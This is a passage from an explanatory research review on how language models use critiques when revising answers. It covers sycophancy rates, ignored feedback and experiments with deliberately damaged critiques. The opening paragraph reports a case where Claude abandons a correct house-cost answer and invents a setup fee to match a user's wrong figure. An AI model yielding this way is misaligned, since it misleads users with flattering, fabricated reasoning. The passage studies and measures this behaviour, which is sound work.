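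Chang and Geng also gave models school arithmetic problems along with a user's wrong suggestion for the answer. Across these problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 94.4% of the time after polite critiques and 98.0% after authoritative ones, so politeness isn't always safer. In one problem, Claude correctly calculated that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. A polite critique praised the working, then asked whether the user's figure of $11,403 meant that Claude had missed a setup fee. The problem mentioned no such fee, but Claude added one and changed its answer to $11,403.

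These models are old, and newer ones may abandon right answers less often. The exact rates are also doubtful because a model judged the answers to the causal questions. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as the judge of the same responses, the share of right answers that Claude appeared to abandon rose from 17% to 33%.

### Ignoring good critiques

About half of the errors that Chang and Geng's critic detected remained after revision. Wrong diagnoses explain part of this, because a model that followed one would try to fix the wrong fault. The critic was right 86% of the time when it diagnosed confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the effect, but only 33% of the time when it diagnosed selection bias.

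Models also fail to act on correct critiques. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for copies of gpt-oss-120b to work together on 4,181 olympiad problems. In one, a reviewer sent comments to a solver. In the other, three copies discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. Of the reviewer's warnings, 86% pointed to a real error, compared with 64% in the discussions. But the reviewer's useful critiques changed the next answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% in the discussions. The discussions also solved more problems (89% against 85%).

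The two arrangements differ in too many ways to establish that ignored critiques caused the gap, so Yang and colleagues tested smaller changes. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered accuracy, while placing the critique directly in the solver's working text helped somewhat. The way a critique is given to the reviser can evidently matter as much as the critique's quality.

Models don't always correct their answers, even when the feedback is nearly perfect. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), the model giving feedback had the correct answers, but solvers such as Claude 3.7 still levelled off below the accuracy they should have reached. The study attributes most of the remaining errors to solvers failing to use the feedback rather than to bad feedback.

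*Seq@K* (2026) describes several ways that revisions fail. Some change parts of the answer that nobody questioned and leave the error in place, in one case through all five attempts. On coding tasks, some models resubmit the same code. Other revisions address every point in the feedback but break something that worked before. A failed revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique was wrong.

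### Damaging critiques on purpose

Researchers can damage good critiques and measure what changes, rather than infer a critique's quality from the revision. Cen and colleagues had experts criticise model-written video captions, and a model then revised each caption. The experts could rewrite a critique until the revised caption was correct, and 95% of captions needed only one round. The team then used language models to damage these critiques in one of three ways and trained a captioning model on each version.

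The table uses a caption that wrongly describes a man's clothes as white. The caption score measures overlap with the expert-checked caption. The last column shows how often the trained model could tell a corrected caption from the original; guessing would give 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Example | Caption score | Corrected caption recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | He wears black, not white | 18.2 | 90% |
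| Inaccurate | He wears blue, not white | 12.1 | 47% |
| Incomplete | No mention of his clothes | 12.5 | 57% |
| Without the fix | He isn't wearing white | 13.4 | 67% |

All three kinds of damage made the captions much worse. With inaccurate critiques, the score was practically the same as for a model trained only on finished captions (12.0), so most of the benefit of the critiques was lost. However, these scores are for new captions written by trained models, so they don't show what would happen if someone gave a model a damaged critique and asked it to revise one caption.

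We also can't tell from the table which property matters most, because the three kinds of damage were not equally severe. The inaccurate critiques usually had one wrong detail, while those in the last group had every fix removed. The categories overlap too, because making a one-point critique incomplete meant replacing it with a false statement that the caption was accurate.

Cen and colleagues estimate that 47% of the critiques in Saunders and colleagues' summarisation data don't explain how to fix the problem. In one, the critic only asks for the African Union's response to be included. How much this matters probably depends on whether the model revising the summary can see the article. A model with the article can look up the response, but a model with only the summary would have to invent it.

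### What a good revision says about the explanation

Critique D of the Python function wrongly claims that Python cannot multiply a list by a number. A model given this critique might avoid the multiplication by writing `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The new function would pass every test, although the critique never mentioned the shared list. A false explanation can therefore lead to a correct repair if it points the model to the right line.

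A critique may not need to explain an error for a model to correct it. In an example from *ReCrit* (2026), a model answered that a molecule would produce three peaks in a carbon NMR spectrum. The user only asked the model to verify its answer, and it reconsidered the molecule's symmetry and correctly changed the answer to five.

A successful revision is decent evidence that the original answer was wrong, but weak evidence that the critique identified the error. The same problem affects the records of developers accepting review comments. It also arises when researchers use revisions to choose critiques for training, so *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

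Another remedy is to hide the source from the reviser. For one of their measures, Cen and colleagues gave ChatGPT a caption and a critique but not the video, so any correction had to come from the critique or a guess. Revisions based on their trained critic's critiques scored 15.9, compared with 7.5 for those based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's. This is much better evidence about what a critique contains, although the researchers told ChatGPT that the feedback might be badly written and that it should try to guess the meaning. The method would work less well for code or mathematics, where the reviser can often find the error from the answer alone.

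For those subjects, researchers could give the same model a true critique, a false critique that reaches the same verdict, and a bare statement that the answer is wrong. If all three led to equally good revisions, the explanation would have made no difference. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) ran part of this experiment on small code models, using test output instead of critiques. It found no measurable difference between real test output and a generic placebo, and fresh attempts that ignored the failed program did better than both.
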